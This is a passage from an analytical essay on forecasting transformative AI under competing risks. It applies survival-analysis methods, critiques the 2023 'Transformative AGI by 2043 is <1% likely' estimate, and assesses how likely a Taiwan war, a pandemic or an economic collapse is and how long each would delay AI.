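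Many shocks would slow progress without halting it. If the shock at year 3 only halved the hazard for five years, it would be equivalent to losing two and a half years of progress, and the chance of AI by year 10 would be 61.1%.

Pauses can also happen more than once. Statisticians handle such cases with multi-state models, which follow a subject through several conditions. One is the illness–death model, which *Reflection on modern methods* (2021) compares with competing-risks models. In it, people move from health to illness and from either condition to death, and some versions allow recovery. For AI, the conditions would be "progress under way", "progress paused" and "AI has arrived". Suppose that, while progress is under way, AI has a hazard of 0.10 a year and pauses have a hazard of 0.05 a year. If pauses last four years on average, each year of progress brings an average of 0.05 × 4,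 or 0.2, years of pause. AI takes ten years of progress on average to arrive, so pauses raise the average wait from ten years to twelve.

These calculations assume that the hazard returns to its old level after an interruption. If companies kept buying chips during a ban on large training runs, the hazard might be higher after the ban than before it, and the field would recover some of the lost time. A war that destroyed chip factories could leave the hazard lower for years after the fighting ended.

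### Why the tail moves more than the median

The possibility of a stop hardly affects a forecast for next year. With the constant hazards of 0.10 a year for AI and 0.02 a year for a stop, the chance of AI within a year is 9.5% if stops are impossible and 9.4% if they are possible. A stop is unlikely in so short a time, and it changes the answer only if AI would otherwise have arrived later that year. Over the 34 years to the end of 2060, the possibility of a stop lowers the chance of AI much more, from 96.7% to 81.9%. For short horizons, the reduction is roughly half the product of the two hazards, multiplied by the square of the number of years, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the reduction.

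The same pattern appears in the dates by which AI reaches a given probability:

| Probability that AI has arrived | Years needed if stops are impossible | Years needed if stops are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| 80% | 16.1 | 26.8 |
| 90% | 23.0 | Never |

The 10% date moves by about four days, the median by about eight months, and the 80% date by more than a decade. There is no longer a 90% date, because AI has only an 83.3% chance of ever arriving. The high-probability dates move most because they depend on futures in which AI arrives late, which leave more time for a stop to occur first.

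For this reason, the same allowance for defeaters has a larger effect on forecasters with later dates. In their August 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo's 90% date for the Automated Coder was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070. If AI did not arrive first, a permanent stop with a hazard of 0.02 per year would have a 7% chance of occurring by Kokotajlo's date and a 59% chance by Lifland's. Including this hazard would barely change Kokotajlo's forecast, but it would substantially change the later part of Lifland's.

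The median shifts more if the danger is immediate. If progress had a 30% chance of stopping for good tomorrow and no risk after that, the median in this example would rise from 6.9 years to 12.5. If the chance were above 50%, there would be no median date.

### When AI and its defeaters depend on each other

These examples all assume that the timing of a defeater is unrelated to the pace of AI. The equivalent assumption in medicine, that causes of death are independent, often fails. SEER gives the example of smoking, which affects survival from both lung cancer and heart disease. *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* (Honoré and Lleras-Muney, 2004) adds that risks can be related across a population even if they are independent for each person. Some people are more susceptible to both diseases than others, so those who die early of heart disease are not a random sample of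 those who might have died of cancer.

AI progress and the events that could interrupt it may depend on each other. Fast progress might frighten legislators into passing a ban. A chip shortage might slow AI and make a war over Taiwan more tempting. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could lower the barriers to making biological weapons, which have traditionally required specialist laboratory skills. If so, a pandemic becomes more likely as AI improves, even before AI is transformative.

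A forecast can rise or fall if the hazard of a permanent stop depends on how fast AI progresses. Suppose that fast and slow futures are equally likely, that AI's hazard of arriving is 0.15 a year in fast futures and 0.05 in slow ones, and that the stop hazard averages 0.02 across the two. If the stop hazard is 0.02 in both, AI has a 54.0% chance of arriving within ten years and a 79.8% chance of ever arriving. If fast progress provokes bans, so that the stop hazard is 0.04 in fast futures and zero in slow ones, the ten-year chance falls slightly to 53.2%, but the eventual chance rises to 89.5%. If the stop hazard is instead zero in fast futures and 0.04 in slow ones, the ten-year chance is 55.3% and the eventual chance is 77.8%.

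The effect on the chance that AI ever arrives is larger because slow futures are exposed to a ban for longer. In a fast future, AI usually arrives before a ban even if the yearly chance of a ban is high, whereas in a slow future the same yearly chance accumulates over decades. The belief that fast progress makes a ban more likely is therefore a reason to lower a ten-year forecast a little. But if it implies that bans are unlikely in slow futures, it can also be a reason for more confidence that AI will eventually arrive.

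### What first events can't reveal

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that records of first events alone can't show how far two risks depend on each other, however many records there are. He supposed that each animal in an experiment has a potential survival time for every cause of death, meaning the age at which that cause would kill it if no other could. The experimenter sees only the shortest of these times and the cause it belongs to. Tsiatis showed that for any pattern of such observations, some set of independent survival times would produce exactly the same pattern. A good fit from a model that assumes independence is therefore no evidence that the risks are independent.

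His example has two causes of death, with hazards of 0.1 and 0.2 when each acts alone. The chance that the potential time of death from the first cause exceeds t₁ and that from the second exceeds t₂ is e^(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂), where δ (delta) sets the strength of the dependence. One value he used for δ was 0.02. If the second cause disappeared, the first would kill 63.2% of the animals by age 10. But while both causes are present, an experimenter would observe a hazard for the first cause of 0.1 + 0.02t, which rises with age t. An experimenter who assumed independence would calculate that the first cause alone kills 86.5% by age 10, and could not detect the error even with perfect data.

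Tsiatis's result matters when converting an unconditional forecast into one without defeaters. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 58.2% chance that AI arrives within ten years and an 11.6% chance that a permanent stop comes first. These are the crude probabilities from the constant-hazard example, where the net probability was 63.2%. But the same crude probabilities would fit a net probability as low as 58.2%, if AI would not have arrived by year 10 in any of the stopped futures, or as high as 69.9%, if it would have arrived in all of them. Only an assumption about how the timing of AI and the timing of stops are related can narrow this range.

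Honoré and Lleras-Muney illustrate the same kind of limit with mortality figures. If 15% of people have died of cardiovascular disease by age 60 and 10% have died of cancer, then between 75% and 90% would have survived to 60 if cancer had been the only risk. When they calculated these ranges from American death records for 1970 and 2000, the ranges were too wide to show whether survival from cancer had improved.

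Honoré and Lleras-Muney then added weak assumptions about how mortality had changed, without assuming that cancer and heart disease were independent. The official death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, was almost the same in 2000 as in 1973, and many people had called President Nixon's "war on cancer" a failure. But deaths from heart disease had fallen steeply, which left more people, and perhaps different people, at risk of cancer. Honoré and Lleras-Muney found much larger improvements than earlier estimates had shown.

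*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) established conditions under which data on other characteristics that influence the risks can separate them, despite Tsiatis's result. These conditions are hard to meet even with millions of death certificates, partly because they record only broad categories such as race and marital status. With transformative AI, there is only one history to study, and no first event has occurred yet. Forecasters can still study particular links, for example by asking legislators what would make them support a ban, but they have to judge the overall dependence between the risks themselves and should state what they chose.

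### The same correction in reverse

Transformative AI can prevent a catastrophe, just as a catastrophe can prevent transformative AI. It can also change the world so much that an earlier forecast of catastrophe no longer applies. An appendix to Clancy's report corrects for this. He wanted to know the risk of a pandemic from an engineered pathogen in a world like today's, and took his forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 4%, and experts 10.25%, that such a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100.

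Clancy treated those numbers as unconditional, meaning they already accounted for the chance that extinction or transformative AI would come first. To estimate that chance, he took each group's forecast of human extinction by 2100 and subtracted the part due to engineered pathogens, which left 0.9% for superforecasters and 5.1% for experts. He then added the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, his proxy for transformative AI. Superforecasters put this at 2.75% and AI experts at 25%, for totals of 3.65% and 30.1%.

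Clancy assumed that pandemics would be impossible after either event and divided each pandemic forecast by the chance that neither would occur. This raised the superforecasters' figure from 4% to 4.16% and the experts' from 10.25% to 14.62%. The experts' figure changed more because they thought transformative AI much more likely. As with AI forecasts, the correction was smaller for nearer dates, and the experts' forecast for 2030 rose only from 1.22% to 1.26%.

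This correction is in the right direction but probably too large. By dividing this way, Clancy treated every future in which transformative AI arrives by 2100 as free of pandemics, but a pandemic could still happen in 2050 if AI arrives in 2090. With constant, independent hazards, the experts' forecasts imply a pandemic risk of about 12% by 2100 if neither extinction nor transformative AI could come first, so the correction should be less than half as large as Clancy's. The 30.1% may also be too high, because some of the experts' extinction risk probably comes from transformative AI, and adding the probabilities of extinction and transformative AI would then count those futures twice.

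The assumption of independence is also doubtful, given Clancy's own argument that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. If fast AI progress raises the risk of a pandemic, the futures that reach 2100 without transformative AI are mostly those with slower progress and fewer AI-assisted attacks, so their risk of an engineered pandemic would be lower than 12%.

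## Multiplying in the chance of derailment: the 2023 estimate of under 1%

In June 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer, an AI director at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* gave wars, pandemics and other disruptions their own probabilities and multiplied them into the forecast.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose rules defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They called this "transformative AGI" and set the cost at $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work. This is much harder to reach than transformative AI. A system that doubled the size of the world economy but could not do manual work such as repairing boilers would not qualify. Sanders thought AGI in a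 looser sense was far more likely by 2043.

### The ten factors

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
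| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding, so a forecaster can multiply the probabilities even if the steps depend on one another.

The technical factors alone bring the forecast down to 1.06%. The five derailment factors multiply to 37.7%, which lowers it further to 0.4%, below the 1% in the paper's title. Setting the 16% for running costs to 100% would raise the final figure to 2.5%, more than removing all five derailment factors would. The 16% depends heavily on the paper's estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second.

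### Where the derailment figures come from

The authors considered only the most severe events as possible derailments, which ruled out most wars and recessions. They assumed that a good fraction of these severe events would still leave time to reach transformative AGI by 2043. Their yardstick for rare disasters was a once-a-century event. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, its chance over 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%.

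Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war well above that yardstick, at 40% by 2042, because they thought a world on course for transformative AGI would be more prone to war. They gave such a war a 75% chance of causing a delay past 2043, so the chance of derailment by war is 30%. Their main example was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made all the most advanced AI chips. Sanders expected the loss of TSMC to cause a delay of a handful of years. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, would have to buy capacity from Samsung, adapt its designs to Samsung's factories and wait while Samsung built more of them. If Nvidia were already using Samsung's factories by then, it would have no spare capacity.

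The 90% chance of avoiding derailment by pandemics is 95% for natural ones multiplied by 95% for engineered ones. The authors thought natural pandemics were less likely to disrupt a world on course for transformative AGI than an ordinary future, and engineered pandemics more likely. They assumed the chance of a severe depression was about 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over 20 years, and halved it to allow for depressions that would not delay transformative AGI past the deadline.

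They also thought regulation more likely in a world on course for transformative AGI. The 10% for AI-caused delay covers setbacks that AI systems themselves cause, such as an accident that frightens companies into switching off their best models. No historical count of AI bans or AI disasters could serve as a base rate, so the figures for regulation and AI-caused delay rest more on judgement than the figure for depressions does.

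### Order in time and order in logic

The essay drew about 90 comments online, and Sanders answered many of them. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the technical and derailment factors were consistent with each other. He argued that if the technical steps have only a 1% chance of success by 2043, any success will probably come just before the deadline. That would leave little time afterwards for a war or pandemic, so a 62% chance of derailment would be far too high.

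Ngo saw that the authors might instead mean that the technical steps *would have* succeeded without a disruption. A pandemic in 2025 could then count as a derailment. But he thought they did not keep to this meaning, because when they estimated the chance of a derailment such as an engineered pandemic, they often assumed that AGI already existed.

Sanders replied that this was what they meant. The technical factors give the probability of transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the other five give the chance of avoiding derailment in a world that is otherwise on track. He also expected AGI to exist for quite some time before it became cheap and capable enough to be transformative, so early AGI could contribute to a pandemic in the meantime. His answer makes the calculation coherent. In competing-risks terms, the 1.06% is a net probability, calculated as if derailment could not happen,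 and the 0.4% is a crude probability, which accounts for the risk of derailment.

### Do the factors depend on each other?

Sanders's answer also requires a reader to estimate the risk of war in a world where companies are building chip factories at enormous speed. Ngo pointed out that Taiwan would probably matter much less in that world. He found a 30% chance of derailment by war reasonable if chip production stayed concentrated in Taiwan, but not if it was on course to grow massively. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that he and Allyn-Feuer might have relied too much on the present distribution of factories.

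Ngo made a similar argument about regulation. Strict rules would slow research on algorithms and hardware, so if both are advancing quickly, strict rules are probably not in place. The authors had adjusted in the opposite direction because they thought progress provokes regulation. Both effects are plausible, and the model's 70% doesn't show how the authors weighed them.

Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, thought a severe depression would be much less likely once AI was doing, say, a fifth of the work people did in 2022. He also estimated that one financial crisis in ten would substantially derail transformative AGI, compared with the paper's assumption of one in two. He had looked at scientific papers, patents, the size of AI models and the strength of chess programs, and found no slowdown after past crises. Sanders replied that forecasters cannot count on AGI to supply the economic growth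 needed to build the first AGI. His reply answers Grunewald's first point but not the evidence from past crises. Using Grunewald's one in ten would raise the estimated chance of avoiding derailment by a depression from 95% to 99%, but the final result would still round to 0.4%.

The derailments may also depend on one another. The commenter zchuang argued that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were part of one causal chain, and proposed treating all delays as a single factor. Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of roughly the past hundred years looked fairly independent. He added that a forecaster who combined them would still have to start from the frequency of each.

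Overlap among the five derailment risks could raise the forecast to at most 0.74%. In that extreme case, pandemics, depressions and the other risks would strike only in futures already derailed by war, and the chance of avoiding all five would be 70% instead of 37.7%. If the figures are truly conditional, as intended, they already allow for any overlap and need no correction.

### Delay counted as failure

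Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned what the 70% for war represented. A war over Taiwan would make AGI harder to build but not impossible, so AGI could still arrive by 2043 even if one happened. He concluded that the 70% was the factor by which forecasters multiply their forecast after considering war, rather than the probability of a separate event.

Sanders replied that the figures were the chances that war, pandemic or depression would not delay transformative AGI beyond 2043, not the chances of avoiding such events. He and Allyn-Feuer rated derailment fairly likely because their technical forecast was so pessimistic. A short delay would make transformative AGI late if it would barely meet the deadline even in good conditions, but would matter much less if it could come early. Ben West, another commenter, agreed that a delay of a couple of years would probably be decisive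 if most of the probability lay in the last few years before 2043.

The derailment factors therefore depend on the technical forecast as well as on the state of the world. The paper advises readers to use a lower probability of derailment if they expect AGI within five to ten years.

A later deadline has a similar effect. Sanders guessed 3% for 2053 "without much thought", more than seven times the 0.4% for 2043. He reasoned that ten more years would give the world time to "recover from rare setbacks" and let developers build more factories and collect more training data. The paper's forecast for 2100 was 41%, so the 0.4% does not imply that wars and bans were expected to stop AI for good.

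### The multiple-stage objection

Several readers thought the essay was a clear case of what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Dividing an outcome into enough necessary steps, each with a probability below 100%, can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that do happen. People who reason this way often forget that a step may be unnecessary because the outcome can be reached another way. They may also underestimate the probability of later steps because they fail to imagine how different the world would be if all the earlier ones had succeeded.

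Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this. They admitted that any model which multiplies ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low answer, but denied having made either mistake. They said they had chosen generic steps, which did not assume a particular algorithm or design, and had used conditional probabilities throughout. For example, their 46% for chip and power production was far higher than the chance they would have given without assuming success in the earlier steps. One reader also defended the method, noting that companies often use it with reasonable success to predict how many potential customers will buy.

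Christiano had a more precise objection. If five independent quantities are each equally likely to be above or below average, their sum has a 50% chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32, or about 3%. Using the second figure to estimate the first gives an answer that is much too low. AI development resembles the sum in some respects, because a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots.

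Sanders answered that their probabilities were conditional. Christiano rightly replied that this did not help. In his example, the chance that all five quantities are above average is 1 in 32 even if each probability is conditional on the earlier ones. The arithmetic is correct, but it calculates the wrong probability. The paper's running-cost factor does allow for AI much more efficient than a brain, as Christiano acknowledged, so the model includes some of these trade-offs. But it leaves out others, such as an unexpectedly good algorithm that makes up for three years of lost chip production.

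Christiano thought that a good record on past questions would outweigh his doubts about the method. Sanders had come 15th of about 10,000 people in a technology forecasting tournament, but he advised Christiano not to put much weight on that. Many of the questions concerned events months or a few years away, such as when Amazon would offer drone delivery, so success on them is weak evidence about a 20-year forecast with ten steps.

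### Adding events that speed AI up

Grunewald noticed that the model has a separate factor for the chance that a surprise such as a war slows AI, which lowers the estimate, but includes the chance that the same war speeds AI up only in the technical factors, if at all. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 *more* likely, and a higher chance if the war began by 2030.

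Ngo proposed a model with three estimates instead of ten:

- the chance that the world is on track for transformative AGI if nothing extreme happens,
- the chance that something derails it if it is on track,
- the chance that something "rerails" it if it is not.

Ngo's examples of rerailing events were an international race like the space race, an expensive AGI that provides key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. He gave each an illustrative 5% chance of putting the world back on track. The chance of at least one doing so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. With the paper's other figures, the total is 0.99 × 14.3% + 0.01 × 38%, or about 14.5%, which is about 36 times the original estimate. Ngo got 14.2% because he rounded along the way.

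Ngo expected Sanders and Allyn-Feuer to object that derailing is easier than rerailing, since on their numbers a world that is on track barely meets the deadline, while one that is off track may miss it by decades. He agreed, but said that even a 1% chance for each rerailing event would give a total of about 3.3%. Sanders conceded that he and Allyn-Feuer had not given rerailing events explicit probabilities, and said that including them was very reasonable.

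The 14.5% probably counts some favorable developments twice. Sanders wrote that the technical factors already assume that early AGI will rapidly accelerate progress and investment, which covers part of what Ngo called rerailing. Still, the comparison shows how fragile a very small forecast is. When the starting figure is 1%, any overlooked route with a probability of a few percent would change the forecast more than all five derailments together.

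### Using the derailment factors today

Progress since 2023 has made the estimates for the software steps outdated. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. That forecast makes it hard to defend a 40% chance that the algorithms for AGI will still be missing in 2043, or a 60% chance that AGIs will not learn faster than humans. The 16% for running costs also looks too low. One commenter observed in 2023 that GPT-4 already wrote text for much less than $25 an hour. The factors for robots and for chip and power production remain more uncertain because they depend on factories as well as software.

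If the first three factors are set to 100% and the rest stay the same, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is 27.6% before derailment and 10.4% after it. Derailment then removes 17 percentage points, compared with less than one in the original model. But 10.4% is also too low, because the derailment factors are meant for a technology that would arrive close to the deadline, if at all. A forecaster who expects it in the early 2030s should not multiply by their product, 37.7%.

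Some of the figures behind that 37.7% are still useful separately. The 40% chance of a severe war, spread evenly over 20 years, is about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. A forecaster can start from that rate. The 75% chance that such a war causes a fatal delay depends on the deadline, so the forecaster would have to estimate how often a war would push their own date for transformative AI past their own deadline. The depression estimate can be split in the same way, into a 0.5% yearly chance of a depression and a 50% chance that it causes a fatal delay.

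Ngo preferred to leave regulation out in most conversations about AI risk, because he typically wanted to describe what would happen if people did nothing about the risk. Removing the regulation factor raises the chance of avoiding derailment in the 2023 model from 37.7% to 53.9%.

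## War, pandemic and economic collapse: how likely, and how long a delay

How long a war, pandemic or depression would delay AI depends on which of the things AI development needs it disrupts, such as chips, electric power, money or researchers. A war over Taiwan would mainly threaten the supply of chips, a pandemic the researchers, and an economic collapse the money.

### Taiwan and the supply of chips

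Most wars have little effect on AI development. Since 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold annually. It now equals 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip (Taipei Times, 2026). A war over Taiwan would be different because TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026). TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking is lower, at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan), because that market includes older and simpler chips.

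Taiwan also makes around 90% of the world's AI servers, according to the Lowy Institute. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. A blockade could stop much of this production without damaging any factories, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel.

An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of fast memory, joined by advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. If Taiwan's factories closed, governments could order plants elsewhere to make AI processors instead of phone chips. They could not divert much packaging from other products, because AI already uses nearly all of it, and TSMC does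 most of the packaging in Taiwan.

TSMC is building replacements in Arizona. Its first plant there has produced chips in volume since late 2024, using a process about two generations behind the newest. In 2027, the second should begin making chips one generation newer, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority. TSMC plans to start installing equipment in the third plant in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*, that plant should be finished between 2028 and 2030, and Taiwanese law forbids TSMC to take its most advanced process abroad. The company also wants to open an advanced packaging facility in Arizona before 2029 (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026).

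By July 2026 TSMC had committed $265 billion to 12 American facilities, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). In December it announced another $100 billion, Deutscher reported in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026). The plants announced by July would eventually hold about 30% of TSMC's capacity for its newest generations of chips. But the Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, and Taiwan has called a shift of that size "impossible", according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. The Arizona plants therefore offer limited protection against a war before about 2029, and considerably more against one in the mid-2030s.

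If the world's computing power grows 3.3-fold in a year, chips installed during that year supply about 70% of the total at the year's end. A war that halted chip production for a year would therefore leave the world with 30% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and a two-year halt would leave it with 9%. Existing data centres would keep running, so AI progress would slow sharply but not stop immediately.

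### The chance of a war over Taiwan

US officials think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to people familiar with their thinking whom Reuters interviewed for *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 2026). President Xi Jinping told China's armed forces to be ready by 2027, but an anti-corruption campaign has delayed their preparations and reduced a military commission from seven members to two active ones, including Xi. Some Chinese officials also hope that Taiwan's 2028 election will produce a friendlier government. If the ruling party wins again, the people interviewed expect the danger to rise from 2028.

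Others have made the same case in public. The US diplomat Michael DeSombre said investors were overestimating the chance of a conflict by 2027 (Taipei Times, *Strait war risk exaggerated*, 2026), and Liu's *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (2026) called the countdown to a 2027 invasion a mirage. Diplomats have an interest in calming investors, so the anonymous officials' account of specific military delays is better evidence than DeSombre's reassurance.

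Forecasting sites gave substantial probabilities before this reassessment. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes Manifold. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, the blogger Anatoly Karlin quotes Metaculus and adds his own range.

| Event | Deadline | Probability | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Taiwan | End of 2027 | 22% | Manifold |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Before 2030 | 37% | Manifold |
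| War between the US and China | Before 2035 | 13% | Metaculus |
| War between the US and China | By 2050 | Above 10%, below 50% | Karlin |

The Manifold and Metaculus figures are compatible only if the United States would usually stay out of a war over Taiwan. An invasion could close TSMC's factories even without American involvement, so the chance of an invasion matters more for AI. That estimate probably leaves out blockades, which could also stop chip exports.

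Manifold's two figures imply a 19% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none has happened by then. If US officials are right about 2027 and the chance of an invasion before 2028 is only 3%, the chance before 2030 falls from 37% to about 22%. The Metaculus figure is equivalent to roughly 1.4% a year, which gives 5% by the end of 2030 and 18% by the end of 2040. The 2023 estimate's rate for severe wars, about 2.5% a year, gives 10% and 30% by the same dates. A forecaster could reasonably choose from 5% to 25% for 2030 and from 20% to 40% for 2040.

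Competition over AI might raise these numbers. According to Lawfare, China's leaders might try to slow American progress if they concluded that the United States was close to a decisive breakthrough. They could do so by destroying TSMC's factories, though it isn't clear that Xi and his colleagues believe such a breakthrough is near. Karlin thinks AI rivalry greatly raises the risk of war, because the side that is behind has reason to use sabotage and other aggressive measures.

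The Council on Foreign Relations article takes a different view of China's motives. China wanted Taiwan long before language models existed, and its regulators are considering a rule that would stop Chinese companies from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. That would be an odd policy for a government planning to seize TSMC for its chips, but it would also leave China with less to lose if the factories were destroyed. AI competition probably makes war more likely, mainly by giving China a reason to deny chips to the United States. None of these sources estimates the size of the increase, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that Xi could also go to war for reasons unrelated to AI.

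### How long a war would delay AI

Estimates of the recovery time range from 20 months to 15 years. The 20-month figure, which *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* takes from an earlier report, is the time other companies would need to catch up with TSMC. Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation to market in early 2026, months before TSMC's first was due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But they lack the capacity to replace TSMC's output. The 15-year figure comes from a much more pessimistic analysis in which world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s.

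TSMC's experience suggests that new capacity takes years to build even in peacetime. Its first American venture, WaferTech, took four years to run normally, and even then its profit margins were 20–25% lower than those of TSMC's Taiwanese plants on identical products, according to SemiAnalysis. The first Arizona plant took about four years from announcement to volume production, during which engineers and suppliers in Taiwan could help. Vision of Humanity expects the United States, the European Union, South Korea and Japan to recover best because they are already investing in domestic production.

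Karlin guesses that a conventional war between the United States and China would delay AGI by perhaps five years, or longer if the war produced governments more hostile to markets and technology. He calls this an intuition and offers no calculation. Five years is plausible as a middle estimate because it allows about four years to build new plants and some time to restore their supply chains. The delay would be shorter if Taiwan's factories survived, or if the war began after the Arizona plants had opened.

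Karlin guesses that a nuclear war that destroyed San Francisco, Beijing and a large share of American and Chinese industry and data centres would delay transformative AI by several decades. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of nuclear weapons killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period at 0.5% by 2030 and 1.83% by 2050. Linear interpolation gives about 1.2% by 2040. The war Karlin describes could kill far fewer people, so it must be somewhat more likely.

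### Whether a war could speed AI up

The Second World War accelerated the development of computers, and some critics expect military spending in another great war to do the same for AI. Karlin doubts this. He says that the cost of an advanced chip factory doubles about every four years, and that hundreds of millions of military drones would compete with AI laboratories for the remaining chips. He adds that the United States could afford the atomic bomb because its economy was three times the size of Germany's, whereas China's economy is now about as large as America's.

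The comparison with the 1940s also fails for the simpler reason that AI companies already have the money and customers that the war gave computer designers. The designers of ENIAC, an early computer that the US Army paid for, lacked both until the war, but factories were already mass-producing vacuum tubes for radios, and ENIAC contained about 18,000 of them. TSMC's chief executive has said that the industry is short of chips rather than power, according to Stratechery, and a war over Taiwan would make that shortage much worse.

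However, a tense peace might well speed up AI, because both governments could spend heavily while Taiwan's factories kept running. A war somewhere else might also speed it up. A forecaster who lowers the chance of early AI to allow for a Taiwan war should also consider raising it a little to allow for an arms race without one.

### Pandemics

Four pandemics have each killed at least a million people since 1918: influenza in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and COVID-19. That gives a rough base rate of about 3.7% a year, which implies a 14% chance of another by the end of 2030 and a 40% chance by the end of 2040.

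COVID-19 had no visible effect on the pace of AI. OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in May 2020, and DeepMind's AlphaFold made its breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins later that year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats the growth of both AI's abilities and the computing power behind it as constant from 2019 to 2025, which includes the whole pandemic. Such data include so few AI models from before 2023 that a delay of a few months could easily go unnoticed, though a delay of years would be visible.

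AI researchers could work from home in 2020, and most chip factories stayed open. Carmakers suffered badly from a chip shortage because they had cancelled orders in the spring and electronics makers had taken the factory capacity. The pandemic may even have helped AI a little by moving work and shopping online, which raised demand for data centres. AI is more exposed to a shortage now because it uses nearly all the world's advanced chip packaging, so the closure of one large plant would affect it immediately.

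A much deadlier pandemic could kill the people who run chip factories, ports and power stations, or keep them at home. The tournament gives some idea of how likely such disasters are. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, over 30 times the share that COVID-19 killed. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe of any kind was 0.85% by 2030, 3.85% by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives a little over 2% by 2040.

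Pandemics make up only part of that total. The superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100 and engineered pathogens 0.8%, compared with 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the organisers' funders worried that open discussion could spread dangerous ideas. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both superforecasters and experts considered a biological catastrophe less likely than a nuclear or AI catastrophe. The forecasts all date from 2022, before anyone could test whether chatbots help people make pathogens.

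A later study asked specifically about that possibility. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. They estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. They then repeated the estimate for several hypothetical levels of AI ability. *AI and Biological Risk* gives the medians for both groups:

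| Assumed ability of AI | Biology experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No particular advance | 0.3% a year | 0.38% a year |
| Matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Enables 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus, and helps with planning and materials | 2.3% | 3% |

AI had probably reached the second level by 2025, when an OpenAI model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own fields. If the experts' estimate of 1.5% a year is right, the chance of such an epidemic is about 6% by the end of 2030 and 19% by the end of 2040. At 0.3% a year, the chances would be about 1% and 4%. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly estimated that AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by one person acting alone from 0.15% to 1.0%.

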